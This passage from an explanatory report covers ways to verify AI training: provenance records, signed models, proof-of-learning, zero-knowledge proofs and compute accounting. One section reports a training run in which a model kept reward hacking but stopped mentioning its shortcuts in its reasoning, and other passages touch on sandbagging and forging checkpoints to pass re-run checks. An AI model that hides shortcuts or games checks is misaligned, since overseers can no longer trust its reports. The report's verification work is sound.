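The third step matters because the developer has to remove names and duplicates before training, and any such change gives the file a new hash. Without a record of the cleaning, nothing connects the hospitals' signed statements to the file the developer trained on.

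### One complete record

This is the record of that cleaning step, with invented entries and shortened hashes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | triage-data-0004, "clean and merge" |
| Output | training-set-v1: 1,000,000 patient records, hash 5b0e…91c7 |
| Inputs | Hospital A: 400,000 records, hash a41f…; Hospital B: 370,000, hash 08d2…; Hospital C: 260,000, hash e97b… |
| Earlier records | Hashes of the three hospitals' signed statements |
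| Permission | Three data agreements, by number; permitted use: training a triage model; end date of each |
| Operation | Drop duplicates, strip names, addresses and patient numbers, merge, sort by arrival time |
| Program | Cleaning script, version 2.3, hash 77ac… |
| Settings | Duplicate means same patient number and same arrival time; 30,000 dropped |
| Environment | Hash of the software package in which the script ran |
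| Known gaps | Hospital C has no records from before 2021 |
| Operator and time | Developer's data team; 3 March 2026, 09:12 to 11:40 UTC |
| Signature | Developer's signature over every field above |
| Log receipt | Entry 48,213 (outside the signature, because the log issues it after the developer signs) |

A reader can check the record counts with arithmetic. The hospitals supplied 400,000 + 370,000 + 260,000 = 1,030,000 records, and the script dropped 30,000 duplicates, leaving one million. An auditor with access to the hospitals' files could also rerun the script on them in the same environment and compare the hash of the result with the recorded hash. This works only if the script produces exactly the same file each time, which is one reason to sort the records.

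The next record in the chain covers training and needs more fields. Alenezi (2026) argues in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* that an AI system's behaviour depends jointly on the version of the code, the data, the definitions of any features computed from the data, the model's weights, the prompt and the environment it runs in. Anyone who wants to reproduce the system's behaviour on a given day needs all six as they were that day. People easily forget the prompt, which contains the standing instructions that accompany each patient's details. A developer could change the triage advice by rewriting the prompt, without changing the weights.

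To trace the finished model, the health service asks somebody with access to hash the file on the server, then looks for the training record that lists this hash as its output. The training record links to the record of the open model and to the record in the table, which links to the three hospitals' records. There are six records and five links, so the verifier checks six signatures, five hashes of earlier records and six log receipts. A computer can do this almost instantly, apart from hashing the model.

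### Which document does which job

Developers already have several kinds of document for recording where data and models came from, and most schemes will need more than one. Datasheets and model cards are written for people, while SPDX, CycloneDX, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) and in-toto are mainly for programs. SPDX and CycloneDX are standard formats for software inventories that now cover AI. SLSA and in-toto come from efforts to stop attackers from adding malicious code to software while it is being built or distributed.

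| Form | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | An account of a dataset: who collected it and why, what is in it, what is missing | Deciding whether the data suits a purpose |
| Model card | An account of a model: intended use, training data, limitations, test results | Deciding whether the model suits a purpose |
| AI bill of materials (SPDX or CycloneDX) | A machine-readable list of the datasets, models, software and licences in a system | Finding every system that contains a faulty or unlawful component |
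| SLSA build record | How, where and from what somebody produced a file, with graded levels of protection for the process | Judging how easily somebody could have tampered with production |
| in-toto record | A signed statement for each step, and a policy on who may perform which steps in what order | Detecting a skipped step or an unauthorised operator |
| OpenSSF model signature | The hashes of all of a model's files, signed by the publisher | Confirming that a download is what the publisher released |

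The record of the cleaning step is closest to an in-toto record, but it also has licence fields, which a bill of materials would hold, and a note on gaps, which belongs in a datasheet. The triage developer could keep its signed records in in-toto's format, generate the bill of materials from them and sign the final model files. Signing a large model requires no special treatment of its contents. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore, a widely used signing system, hashes the content and signs the short hash.

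### How widely developers use them

Model cards are common but often nearly empty. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads among the 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face. It used an open-source tool to convert each publisher's documentation into a CycloneDX bill of materials. The tool found a licence for 73% of the models, a named dataset for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety assessment for 10%. Almost every bill had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than a placeholder.

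The tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although this is a standard heading in a model card and many publishers fill it in. A count of zero probably means that the tool never reads that part of the card. The figures for datasets and licences are more believable, since publishers can enter both as structured tags. Even by these figures, a checker could not begin to trace the data for about six in ten of the models that people download. Models whose pages linked to a research paper were much more likely to name their dataset (65%, against 35% for the rest).

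Erfan and colleagues generated the bills of materials themselves, so their study doesn't show how many publishers issue one. The number is probably small. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe adoption as limited and blame low awareness, immature tools, the effort of keeping the lists current, and competing formats. SPDX has had sections for AI and datasets since version 3.0, but Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026), in *AIGen*, found few practical tools that could fill them in automatically.

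SLSA and in-toto are better established in ordinary software than in AI. In 2025, Spoczynski and colleagues reported that more software vendors were adopting SLSA and that people had begun to use it for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. According to Vandendriessche and colleagues, the big commercial training platforms Google Colab, AWS SageMaker and Kaggle Notebooks have no built-in way to record provenance, so developers who train models there have to add provenance recording separately.

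*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue using the OpenSSF specification, and that Red Hat ships a tool that checks such signatures before a model starts. But the operator has to set up the check by hand. Signing gives no protection if the server loads a model without checking its signature, so a buyer should ask who checks the signatures as well as who signs the models.

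Published counts of datasheets and signed models are hard to find, so it is difficult to say whether either practice is spreading. For now, a buyer should assume that the only record of a downloaded model's origins is its publisher's own description.

### Signed models and unsigned copies

Even a properly signed model may not be the one that people run. Many users download a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The person who made the copy is often a volunteer with no connection to the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider had enough information to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

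Publishers did not record the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion) in any of the 198 cases, though they named the release of the conversion program in 19. The file format has no field for the build environment, which partly explains why it is missing, and its absence doesn't make the files impossible to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four collections. Using only the information on the model cards, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most popular compressed format. After they added two missing facts, seven of the eight files they tried matched exactly on one common type of processor, and five of the eight matched on another.

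One of the missing facts was a setting for how the processor rounds. Some processors multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, rounding once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The difference is tiny, but it can make the conversion program choose a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored bytes. One compiler setting removed the discrepancy on every platform tested and worsened the model's text prediction by only 0.06%. The other missing fact was the recipe that specifies how strongly to compress each part of the model.

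To link the copy to the original, a verifier has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes, which requires a complete record of the conversion. A signature from whoever made the copy is not enough, because someone who had planted a hidden flaw during the conversion could sign the result just as validly. Software engineers have shown that this kind of repeat-and-compare check is feasible at scale, and more than 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system now pass a test of this kind.

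If the triage developer compresses its 16-bit model to 4 bits to save on servers, it needs a seventh record. This should include the compiler settings, the recipe and the hash of any calibration data. Calibration data are sample statistics that help the program decide which weights to preserve most precisely. Liu and Tsai could not recreate one publisher's calibration file exactly, so the developer should keep its own file.

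### How Atlas automates the records

Atlas, the Intel Labs framework, performs most of the six steps automatically. Its attestation client, a program that runs alongside the developer's training software, hashes every dataset and model that enters or leaves a stage and records the settings and operations used during that stage.

The work runs in a secure enclave. The hardware measures the machine's firmware and software, and the client checks these measurements before the job begins. When the job ends, the client signs a record of it with a key that the enclave generated. A cloud company that cut the training short would struggle to produce a valid record of the full job.

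The client also copies the hash of each verified input's record into the new record, forming what Spoczynski and colleagues call a provenance chain. It then submits the record to a transparency log, which also holds "golden values", the known good hashes of models, datasets and software. Atlas can give each stage its own Merkle tree and place the root of the earlier tree inside the later one, so a verifier does not have to search one very large tree.

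The verifier first confirms that the expected parties signed the record and that the file matches its golden value. If both checks pass, it uses the enclave's attestations to confirm that the expected software ran. It then follows the chain back as far as its own policy requires, which might be to the start for a hospital but only to the last release for a research team. The client requests these checks whenever a stage takes in a file, so a developer can learn before training that somebody has swapped a dataset.

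Spoczynski and colleagues tested the system on two models. One was a version of BERT, an older and fairly small language model, which they fine-tuned and deployed. The other was a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, in versions based on language models of about two billion parameters. Recording added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from generating the records. Caching earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half.

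That overhead looks acceptable, but the evidence is limited. Spoczynski and colleagues call their performance tests preliminary and give upper limits rather than detailed measurements. Both models are much smaller than the triage model, let alone the largest commercial ones. Caching also mainly helps developers who repeat similar jobs. A health service that checks a model once must either do all the work or trust a result somebody else has stored.

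Verification time grows in proportion to model size, which could become a problem for large models. At an assumed speed of one billion bytes per second, hashing the 16-billion-byte triage model takes 16 seconds. Hashing a one-trillion-byte model takes about 17 minutes, and hashing 100 saved versions of it takes about 28 hours. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to do this at every stage for very large models. It proposes moving the hashing to the graphics chips (GPUs) that already hold the model and rehashing only the parts that have changed.

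GPUs are also the largest gap in Atlas's coverage. They do most of the computation in training, but the prototype's enclave is on the main processor. Atlas protects data moving between the two, and its designers expect newer GPUs with their own enclaves to close the gap. The designers also leave for future work training spread over many machines, which is how companies build large models.

The design assumes that the log's operator and the verifiers are honest, and it does not cover physical attacks on the enclave. In the prototype, Spoczynski and colleagues ran the verification program inside the client, on the system of the party being examined, because this was easier to implement. In a real scheme, a different party would need to run it.

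### How a sound chain can still mislead

People who fill in records by hand make mistakes and leave things out, as the 211 useful descriptions suggest. Vandendriessche and colleagues try to prevent tampering as well as these errors. On their trial platform, the developer uploads the data and settings, and the platform runs an approved training program, hashes everything and signs a CycloneDX bill of materials. Developers can't run their own code, so they have no easy way to interfere with the record. In the team's tests, the platform detected unauthorised changes to every kind of file and barely slowed the training. It needs no enclave, which makes it easier to install than Atlas, but everyone has to trust whoever runs it. It accepts only certain simple jobs on tables and images, so the triage developer couldn't use it.

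Automation does not help if the information was wrong when it arrived. Suppose Hospital C's export program confuses the time a patient arrived with the time a doctor saw them. The hospital signs the file in good faith, every later hash matches, and the model learns that seriously ill patients can wait. Balan and colleagues describe a related problem with C2PA, the standard Atlas uses as its record format, which is also used to attach signed histories to photographs and other files. Cropping a photograph invalidates the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the cropped version, but the viewer then has to trust that software.

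A missing input is harder to spot than a false one. The triage developer could train the open model on a fourth hospital's records, which it has no right to use, before it turns on recording, and then enter the result as the "open model" at the start of the chain. Every later record would be true, and Atlas would attest to it. The verifier can catch this if the model's original publisher released a hash to compare against. So a verifier should look hardest at the records with nothing before them, and check who signed each one and whether the signer had any reason to lie.

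Finally, a provenance record can be complete and accurate even when the data is unlawful or harmful. LAION-5B is a very large open collection of images that many developers have used to train image generators. Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, as Vandendriessche and colleagues recount. A perfect provenance record for a model trained on LAION-5B would have shown exactly which version the developer used, with valid signatures, but somebody still had to examine the images to find the material. After that, anyone could have searched the records for the dataset's hash to find the models that needed attention.

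The licence field has the same weakness, because a hospital may have lacked the authority to sign its agreement, or patients may have agreed to let their data be used for research but not for a commercial product.

### Moonshot's claim about missing data

It is harder still to show that something was never in the training data. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November. Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training material and from the practice environments used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while keeping general coding skills. The company's evidence, reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), is that the model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar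 version trained without these measures.

Outsiders can test what K3.1 Pro can do. NIST, the American standards agency, had already tested how far the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, could get in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An outsider with the weights and enough computing power could run the same test on K3.1 Pro.

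The result would not settle whether Moonshot removed the data. To measure the effect of the filtering, an outsider would need the unfiltered version for comparison, and only Moonshot has described that version's results. The older model is a poor substitute because too much else changed. According to AsiaOne, the new model outperformed its predecessor despite the filtering. That doesn't refute Moonshot's claim, because a model can learn a lot about breaking software from ordinary material about writing it. A low score wouldn't confirm the claim either, since a company can train a model to refuse or fail at hacking tasks it has already learned to do.

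The weights are billions of numbers with no list of sources. An outsider might get the model to recite a distinctive hacking manual word for word, which would be good evidence that some of the material remained, but failing to find such a passage would prove very little. Since "cyber-related" has no fixed meaning, Moonshot could also claim that a surviving manual was general programming material. The training data would be the natural place to look, but Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that for the previous model Moonshot published only its method of collecting data, not the datasets.

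A provenance record could make the claim much easier to check. Moonshot would commit to the collection before and after filtering, and record the filter's code, its definition of cyber-related material and the number of documents removed. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could then rerun the filter, read a random sample of what remained and estimate how much the filter had missed. If 3,000 randomly chosen documents contained no hacking material, the auditor could be about 95% confident that such material made up less than 0.1% of the collection. In a collection of a billion documents, that would still allow for nearly a million. The auditor would need separate evidence that Moonshot trained the model on the filtered collection and on nothing else.

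## Checking that training was done as described

A finished model contains few clues to how its developer trained it, and the developer can be mistaken about that too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning, which many models produce before they answer. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, such as by editing a program's tests so that a faulty program passes.

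Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Words about hacking became 61% rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

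This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty made it stop mentioning them.

An outsider who had only the finished model and read only its reasoning would probably have concluded that it had become more honest. An outsider who also compared the reasoning with what the model did could have noticed shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention, but not what had caused them. Finding the cause requires the training records, especially the scoring program and the text it received. A checker can test these records by re-running parts of the training, asking for a cryptographic proof, or accounting for the computing power that the developer used.

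### Re-running parts of the training

Training consists of many small updates. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a step like this:

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights, d for the batch of data, f for the update rule and s for the optimiser state, a set of running averages that the rule carries from one step to the next. Anyone who has the inputs and the rule can repeat the step and check whether it produces the same weights. This requires a record of the order of the data and of the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its "random" choices.

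Jia and colleagues proposed using this as evidence in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. The developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimiser state, at regular intervals, and a checker re-runs a few of the intervals. In 2023 Choi and colleagues developed proof-of-training-data, which tests whether a model came from the data its developer declared. A language model does unusually well for a while on examples it has just seen, so a checkpoint carries traces of the latest batches. Part of their work tests for these traces, which takes much less computation than re-running intervals. But as Liu and Sharma point out, the declared data leaves traces even if the developer has added other data, so the test often misses additions.

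*SciCheck* (2026) describes a recent version of the re-running procedure. Suppose the developer of the triage model trains on the million patient records twice, in batches of 100. This takes 20,000 steps, which the developer divides into 1,000 segments of 20 steps.

1. For each segment, the developer saves a checkpoint at the start, a list of the batches used, and the weights at the end.
2. After each full pass through the data, it hashes that pass's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
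3. A random number that did not exist before the root was public decides which segments to check. *SciCheck* suggests the hash of the next block on a blockchain.
4. The developer keeps the chosen segments and deletes the others.
5. The checker confirms that the segment belongs under the published root, loads the starting checkpoint, re-runs the 20 steps and measures how far the result lies from the recorded end weights.

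The developer has to publish before the segments to be checked are drawn, because otherwise it could train the chosen segments honestly and invent the rest. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer publishes only once, after the run, so it has to keep all its checkpoints until then. Because this commitment comes late, *OVIG* fixes the order of the batches before training starts, so that the developer cannot pick batches afterwards to fit an invented result.

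A re-run can expose an error like Google's if the developer declared a different scoring program from the one it used. If Google had declared a program that ignored the reasoning, the re-run would have produced different weights. But if the records contained the program Google actually used, including the mistake, the re-run would match, and somebody would still have to read the code to find the mistake.

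### How many segments to check

If a fraction q of the segments is false and the checker draws k at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With 10% of the segments false and 30 checks, this is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. With 1% false, 30 checks catch the developer only 26% of the time, and 95% confidence takes about 299. (The formula treats each draw as independent. If the checker never draws the same segment twice, about 258 of the 1,000 are enough.)

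Checking uses a share of the run's compute equal to the number of segments checked divided by the total number of segments. For the triage model, 30 checks use 3% of the training compute and 299 use 30%. Dividing the same run into 10,000 segments of two steps each would reduce those shares to 0.3% and 3%, but the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints.

Sampling works well against a contractor who skips a tenth of the job to save money, but poorly against someone who slips one poisoned batch into one segment. In the second case, the chance of detection equals the share of the run that the checker repeats, so repeating 299 of 1,000 segments would miss the false one about 70% of the time.

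For a run as small as this one, the checker might as well repeat everything. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If a patient record has 500 tokens, the run takes

6 × 8 billion parameters × 1 billion tokens = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

A chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice would need about 33 hours. A health service could afford that and would not need to worry about the odds. The harder parts are getting somebody permission to see the patient records and the weights, and storing the checkpoints. Each checkpoint takes up 80 billion bytes, with 16 billion for the weights and 64 billion for the two four-byte averages that the usual update rule keeps for each parameter. A thousand checkpoints come to 80 terabytes. *SciCheck*'s deletion rule halves this because the developer goes through the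 data twice. It would save nothing for a developer who goes through the data only once, as is common with large language models.

### Drift and forged histories

If a checker skipped the checkpoints, repeated the whole run and compared the final hashes, they would probably differ even if everybody was honest, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order of addition can change with the chip, the software and the number of machines.

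Each difference is tiny, but every step builds on the last, and after 20,000 steps the two models may be far apart. Re-running only short segments limits this drift. *SciCheck* also allows small mismatches. It divides the distance between the re-run and recorded weights by the distance the segment moved the weights. If a segment moved them by 5 units and the re-run ends 0.01 units from the recorded weights, the discrepancy is 0.2%, which looks like rounding. A discrepancy of 60% would look too large to be rounding.

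Someone has to choose how large a difference between the re-run and the reported result to accept, and a forger can aim to stay within that threshold. A forger who has stolen a finished model might work backwards, inventing a series of checkpoints that leads to the stolen weights in steps small enough to pass. Another might search for unusual data that moves the weights to the required values. A fixed batch order, commitments made during the run and a starting point that the forger did not choose all make this harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists detecting code and data built to fool a re-run as an open research problem, so a match is better evidence against carelessness and cost-cutting than against skilled forgery.

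### A record of every step

Saving full checkpoints can take almost as long as training. In the triage run, each segment takes about two minutes of one chip's time, while writing an 80-gigabyte checkpoint at one gigabyte per second takes 80 seconds. Liu and Sharma try to avoid most of this delay by taking a small fingerprint of the model at every step.

Their program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the result to make a fingerprint. It then adds a signed entry to a chain, containing fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after the training step and hashes of the batch. It occasionally repeats a step to check that the declared update rule produces the recorded result. The random directions guard against small, targeted changes, because a cheat would have to alter a great many weights to keep the fingerprint the same, and a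 repeated step is likely to reveal that.

Liu and Sharma tested this on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is modest, and 2 billion parameters is much closer to the triage model's size than cryptographers have reached with full proofs of training.

The chain also addresses Moonshot's problem of showing that something was never in the training data. A checker who has both the model and the data can use the record to show that a given passage was not in any batch. The checker could search the data for the passage without the record, but the record adds evidence that the developer used no other data. Because the check compares hashes of text, it would miss a reworded copy of a hacking manual.

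The weak point is the program that signs the entries, which runs on the trainer's own machine. In theory, a general-purpose cryptographic proof could verify it. For speed, the practical version instead relies on obfuscation, which scrambles the program's code so that the trainer supposedly can't copy it, alter it or forge its output. Liu and Sharma state plainly that this is an engineering assumption. It may be good enough for academic papers, their main concern. But people have long been able to break obfuscated copy protection on commercial software, so a regulator facing a company with billions at stake should probably ask for something stronger.

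### Proving a training run in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof of training would show that the committed model came from the committed data by a stated procedure, without anyone rerunning the training. To produce one, the developer has to express the training as equations.

The prover first replaces decimals with whole numbers. Suppose a weight is 0.50, its gradient (how fast the error changes with that weight) is 0.2, and the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment, is 0.1. The new weight should be 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48. Multiplying each number by 1,000 gives 500, 200, 100 and 480, and the update becomes an equation:

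1,000 × (500 − 480) = 100 × 200

Both sides equal 20,000. If the developer had claimed a new weight of 0.49, the left side would be 10,000 and the equation would fail. When a division leaves a remainder, the proof needs extra equations to show that the prover rounded correctly.

Additions and multiplications are easy to write as equations, but other functions in a language model, such as exponentials, are not. For these functions, the prover uses public tables of values and shows that each result appears in the relevant table. More equations link each layer's output to the next layer's input. For every training step, the proof has to cover the calculation of the model's error, the backward calculation that yields the gradients, and the update to the model.

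In simplified form, the prover commits to two polynomials that are identical only if every equation holds, and the checker compares them at one random point instead of checking each equation. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the checker chooses among 2⁶¹ points, a false proof has less than one chance in a trillion of passing.

Proofs of training are hard to scale to large models. In Balan and colleagues' review of the main systems up to 2025, the largest network with a stated size has 10 million parameters. zkDL proves one update of that network in under a second, a figure that *Training Witnesses* (2026) still cites as a reason to look for something faster. Another system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A survey,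 *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), describes the whole field as beginning to build prototypes.

The triage model has 800 times as many parameters as zkDL's network. If proving time grew in proportion, proving each update could take 800 seconds, and proving all 20,000 could take about 185 days, compared with 33 hours to train the model on one chip. This extrapolation is rough because the networks are of very different kinds, but a full proof of training for a commercial language model is unlikely any time soon.

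The finished proofs are small and quick to check. Balan and colleagues report that a proof about the test performance of nanoGPT, a small language model, is 0.7 megabytes and takes under three seconds to check. They also report prices for ZKAudit, which is used to prove a training run and then answer an auditor's questions about the model. The prices ranged from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456 for an audit of how the result would have changed under different conditions.

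Some systems save work by combining proofs with sampling. VeriML proves only randomly chosen training steps. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, a step took 1.5 seconds to run and 16.7 seconds to prove, about eleven times as long. The sampling arithmetic above applies to VeriML too, so it is also weak against a single bad batch.

These proofs hide the data and the weights. But the checker has to know which equations to check, and those equations reveal the model's architecture and how the developer trained it, which many companies keep secret. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check the proof in private and issue a certificate. The company could then keep those details from the public, but the public would have to trust the regulator.

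Liang and colleagues need less computation because they prove less. The developer commits to its finished weights before the auditor chooses some texts, so it can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts the texts. For the main operations, with texts of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. An auditor could use this to check a claim that fine-tuning improved a model, or to look for signs that it has memorised a particular patient's record. Because the proof doesn't cover training, the proving time doesn't depend on how long training took, but the method also would not have revealed Google's accidental penalty.

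### Accounting for computing power

Two reports on how governments could check each other's AI projects rely heavily on chips and electricity, which are easier to inspect than code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) addresses, among other things, how to show that a data centre is not carrying out a large training run. A report by Baker and colleagues for the research organisation RAND covers rules on any project that uses thousands of AI chips for months. Both assume that a state is trying hard to cheat, which is a tougher test than most regulators face. In the view of both reports, many of the methods would also work for domestic rules.

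The basic idea is an account of chip-hours. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and runs for 90 days.

100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours

At the speed assumed for the triage run, one chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California and New York, would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 32% of the total. If the operator can prove that it spent more than 68% of its chip-hours on other work, too few remain for such a run. To rule out a run at the EU's threshold of 10²³ operations, it would have to account for 99.97%, which is unrealistic. The triage run, at 33 chip-hours, would be far too small to detect this way. Accounting can therefore rule out very large secret projects but is of little use for small ones. An operator could also spread a large run over several data centres, so inspectors have to add up the unaccounted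 chip-hours across all of them.

The totals are less exact than they look because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations may be honest repetition or something else.

Accounting also needs evidence of what each chip was doing. The simplest evidence is a registry in which the operator records every job. A cloud company's usage records are better, because the developer doesn't write them. They could show that a contractor who charged for 33 chip-hours of training used only ten. But chip-hours measure only the amount of computing, not what was computed. A run with Google's mistaken penalty would have used about as much computing power as one without it.

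Network measurements can separate training from ordinary use. Many groups of chips training a model together have to exchange gradients for all its weights, whereas chips answering users send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside and very slow links outside. Suppose a pod's outside link is just fast enough to send a million tokens a second at four bytes each, or 4 million bytes per second. Sending one full set of gradients for an 8-billion-parameter model over that link, at two bytes per parameter, would take more than an hour. Inspectors could enforce such a limit with network equipment and cameras, without reading any code. However, the limit would hinder legitimate services that handle images or video, and better methods for training over slow connections could defeat it.

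Baker and colleagues also consider network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that someone can compare it with the declared job. Power meters are simpler but easier to fool. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could make training look like ordinary use by running it perhaps 20% slower. They propose letting an inspector read the code once while recording the power use of an approved job, then comparing later readings with that pattern.

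Hardware makers could also build the checks into the chip, or into a secure processor beside it in a tamper-proof box. Such a processor could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the registry, or block connections to other chips. Researchers call these designs FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test the separate processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They estimate that building the same security into the chip itself would take three to five years.

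The table gives their estimates of how feasible each method is and how long it would take to develop.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of all jobs, with checkpoints, data and seeds | High | Under 1 year | It is only the operator's word until somebody tests it |
| Re-running samples of declared jobs | Medium | 1 to 5 years | It needs a data centre that all sides trust with their secrets |
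| Slow links between pods of chips | High | Under 1 year | Training methods may adapt |
| Recorded patterns of power and network use | High | Under 2 years | Inspectors must see the code again after each major change |
| Accounting for all chip-hours | Medium | Under 1 year | Repeated calculations blur the totals |
| Secure processors on or beside chips | Medium | 2 to 5 years | Somebody must mass-produce new hardware |

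These estimates date from November 2024 and assume that somebody does the work, so a method estimated at "under 1 year" may not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart said that most of the methods in their report needed years of research. Baker and colleagues reach a similar view, though their summary gives no comparable timetable. They describe six layers of checks, each of which might eventually work on its own: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect a determined state to get around the technical layers until research has advanced considerably. The layers that depend on people are closer to being ready, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

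Access can also make up for missing technology, because an inspector who is allowed to read the code doesn't need a new chip to find out what it does. A company may agree to this access, but two rival governments probably won't. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures a state would guard its model code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

### The gaps between the proofs

Even a perfect proof of training covers only one stage of the pipeline. Balan and colleagues looked for work that connects such proofs to the stages before and after training, and found two large gaps.

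One gap lies between the raw data and the data that enters training. Developers filter, clean and convert their data, and a full proof would have to cover each of these steps. If a developer uses an AI model to remove unsuitable images, it would have to prove what the model decided about every image. If the images are compressed, it would have to prove that it unpacked them correctly. Balan and colleagues found a few systems that can prove single operations were done correctly, such as filtering or joining tables, but these systems don't cover the conversions that each model requires.

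The other gap is between training and use. Even if one proof shows that a model came from the stated training process and another shows that a model produced a given answer, the user still needs to know that both proofs concern the same model. The two proofs often convert the weights to whole numbers in different ways. This conversion is a problem even for a single proof. Liang and colleagues, for example, prove facts about a whole-number copy of the weights, so a checker also needs evidence that the copy faithfully represents the model in service.

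Balan and colleagues recommend separate proofs, linked by commitments from one stage to the next, over a single proof of everything. Designers would have to rework a single proof for every new model, and the training would have to be proved again each time a nurse asked a question. ZKAudit already links training and answers with commitments, so the second gap can be closed, at least for the models that ZKAudit can handle.

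Some later work links the data more closely to the training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs of fine-tuning that are tied to the data's provenance and the rules for its use, which is what the triage developer needs. *Training Witnesses* links each batch to the step that used it and the last step to the finished weights, but it relies on an obfuscated program, which gives a weaker guarantee. Neither makes zero-knowledge proofs practical for large training runs or provides a way to check which model a server is running.

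Before cryptographers close the first gap, the triage developer can have an auditor re-run the cleaning script and can use Atlas's signed records instead of proofs between the stages. This mixture requires the health service to trust an auditor and a chip manufacturer, but it can cover every stage today for a model of this size.

### Choosing a method

Secrecy usually limits the choice of check more than cost does. A developer that can let one auditor see everything should start with re-running, which is the most informative check and needs the least new technology. The costs in the table come from the examples and tests above, and the sizes are those that researchers have tried or that have been calculated to be feasible.

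| Model | What must stay secret | Method | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10 million parameters | Data and weights, but not the procedure | Zero-knowledge proof of training | From under a second to 15 minutes per step | Whether the data was true or lawful |
| Up to about 10 million parameters | Data, weights and procedure | The same proof, which a regulator checks in private | The same, plus the regulator's time | The public must trust the regulator |
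| Up to about 2 billion parameters | Weights and procedure, from the public | Signed record of every step | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Whether the trainer has broken the signing program |
| 1 to 13 billion parameters | Weights and training data | Proof of how well the finished model predicts an auditor's texts | One to two minutes per test for the main operations | How the developer trained the model |
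| Small fine-tuning run, such as the triage model | Nothing, from one trusted auditor | Re-running every segment | As much computing as the run itself, plus up to 80 terabytes of storage | Skilled forgery within the allowed discrepancy |
| Large training run | Nothing, from an auditor in a trusted data centre | Re-running a random sample | 0.3% of the run for 30 checks out of 10,000 segments; 3% for 299 | A single false segment |
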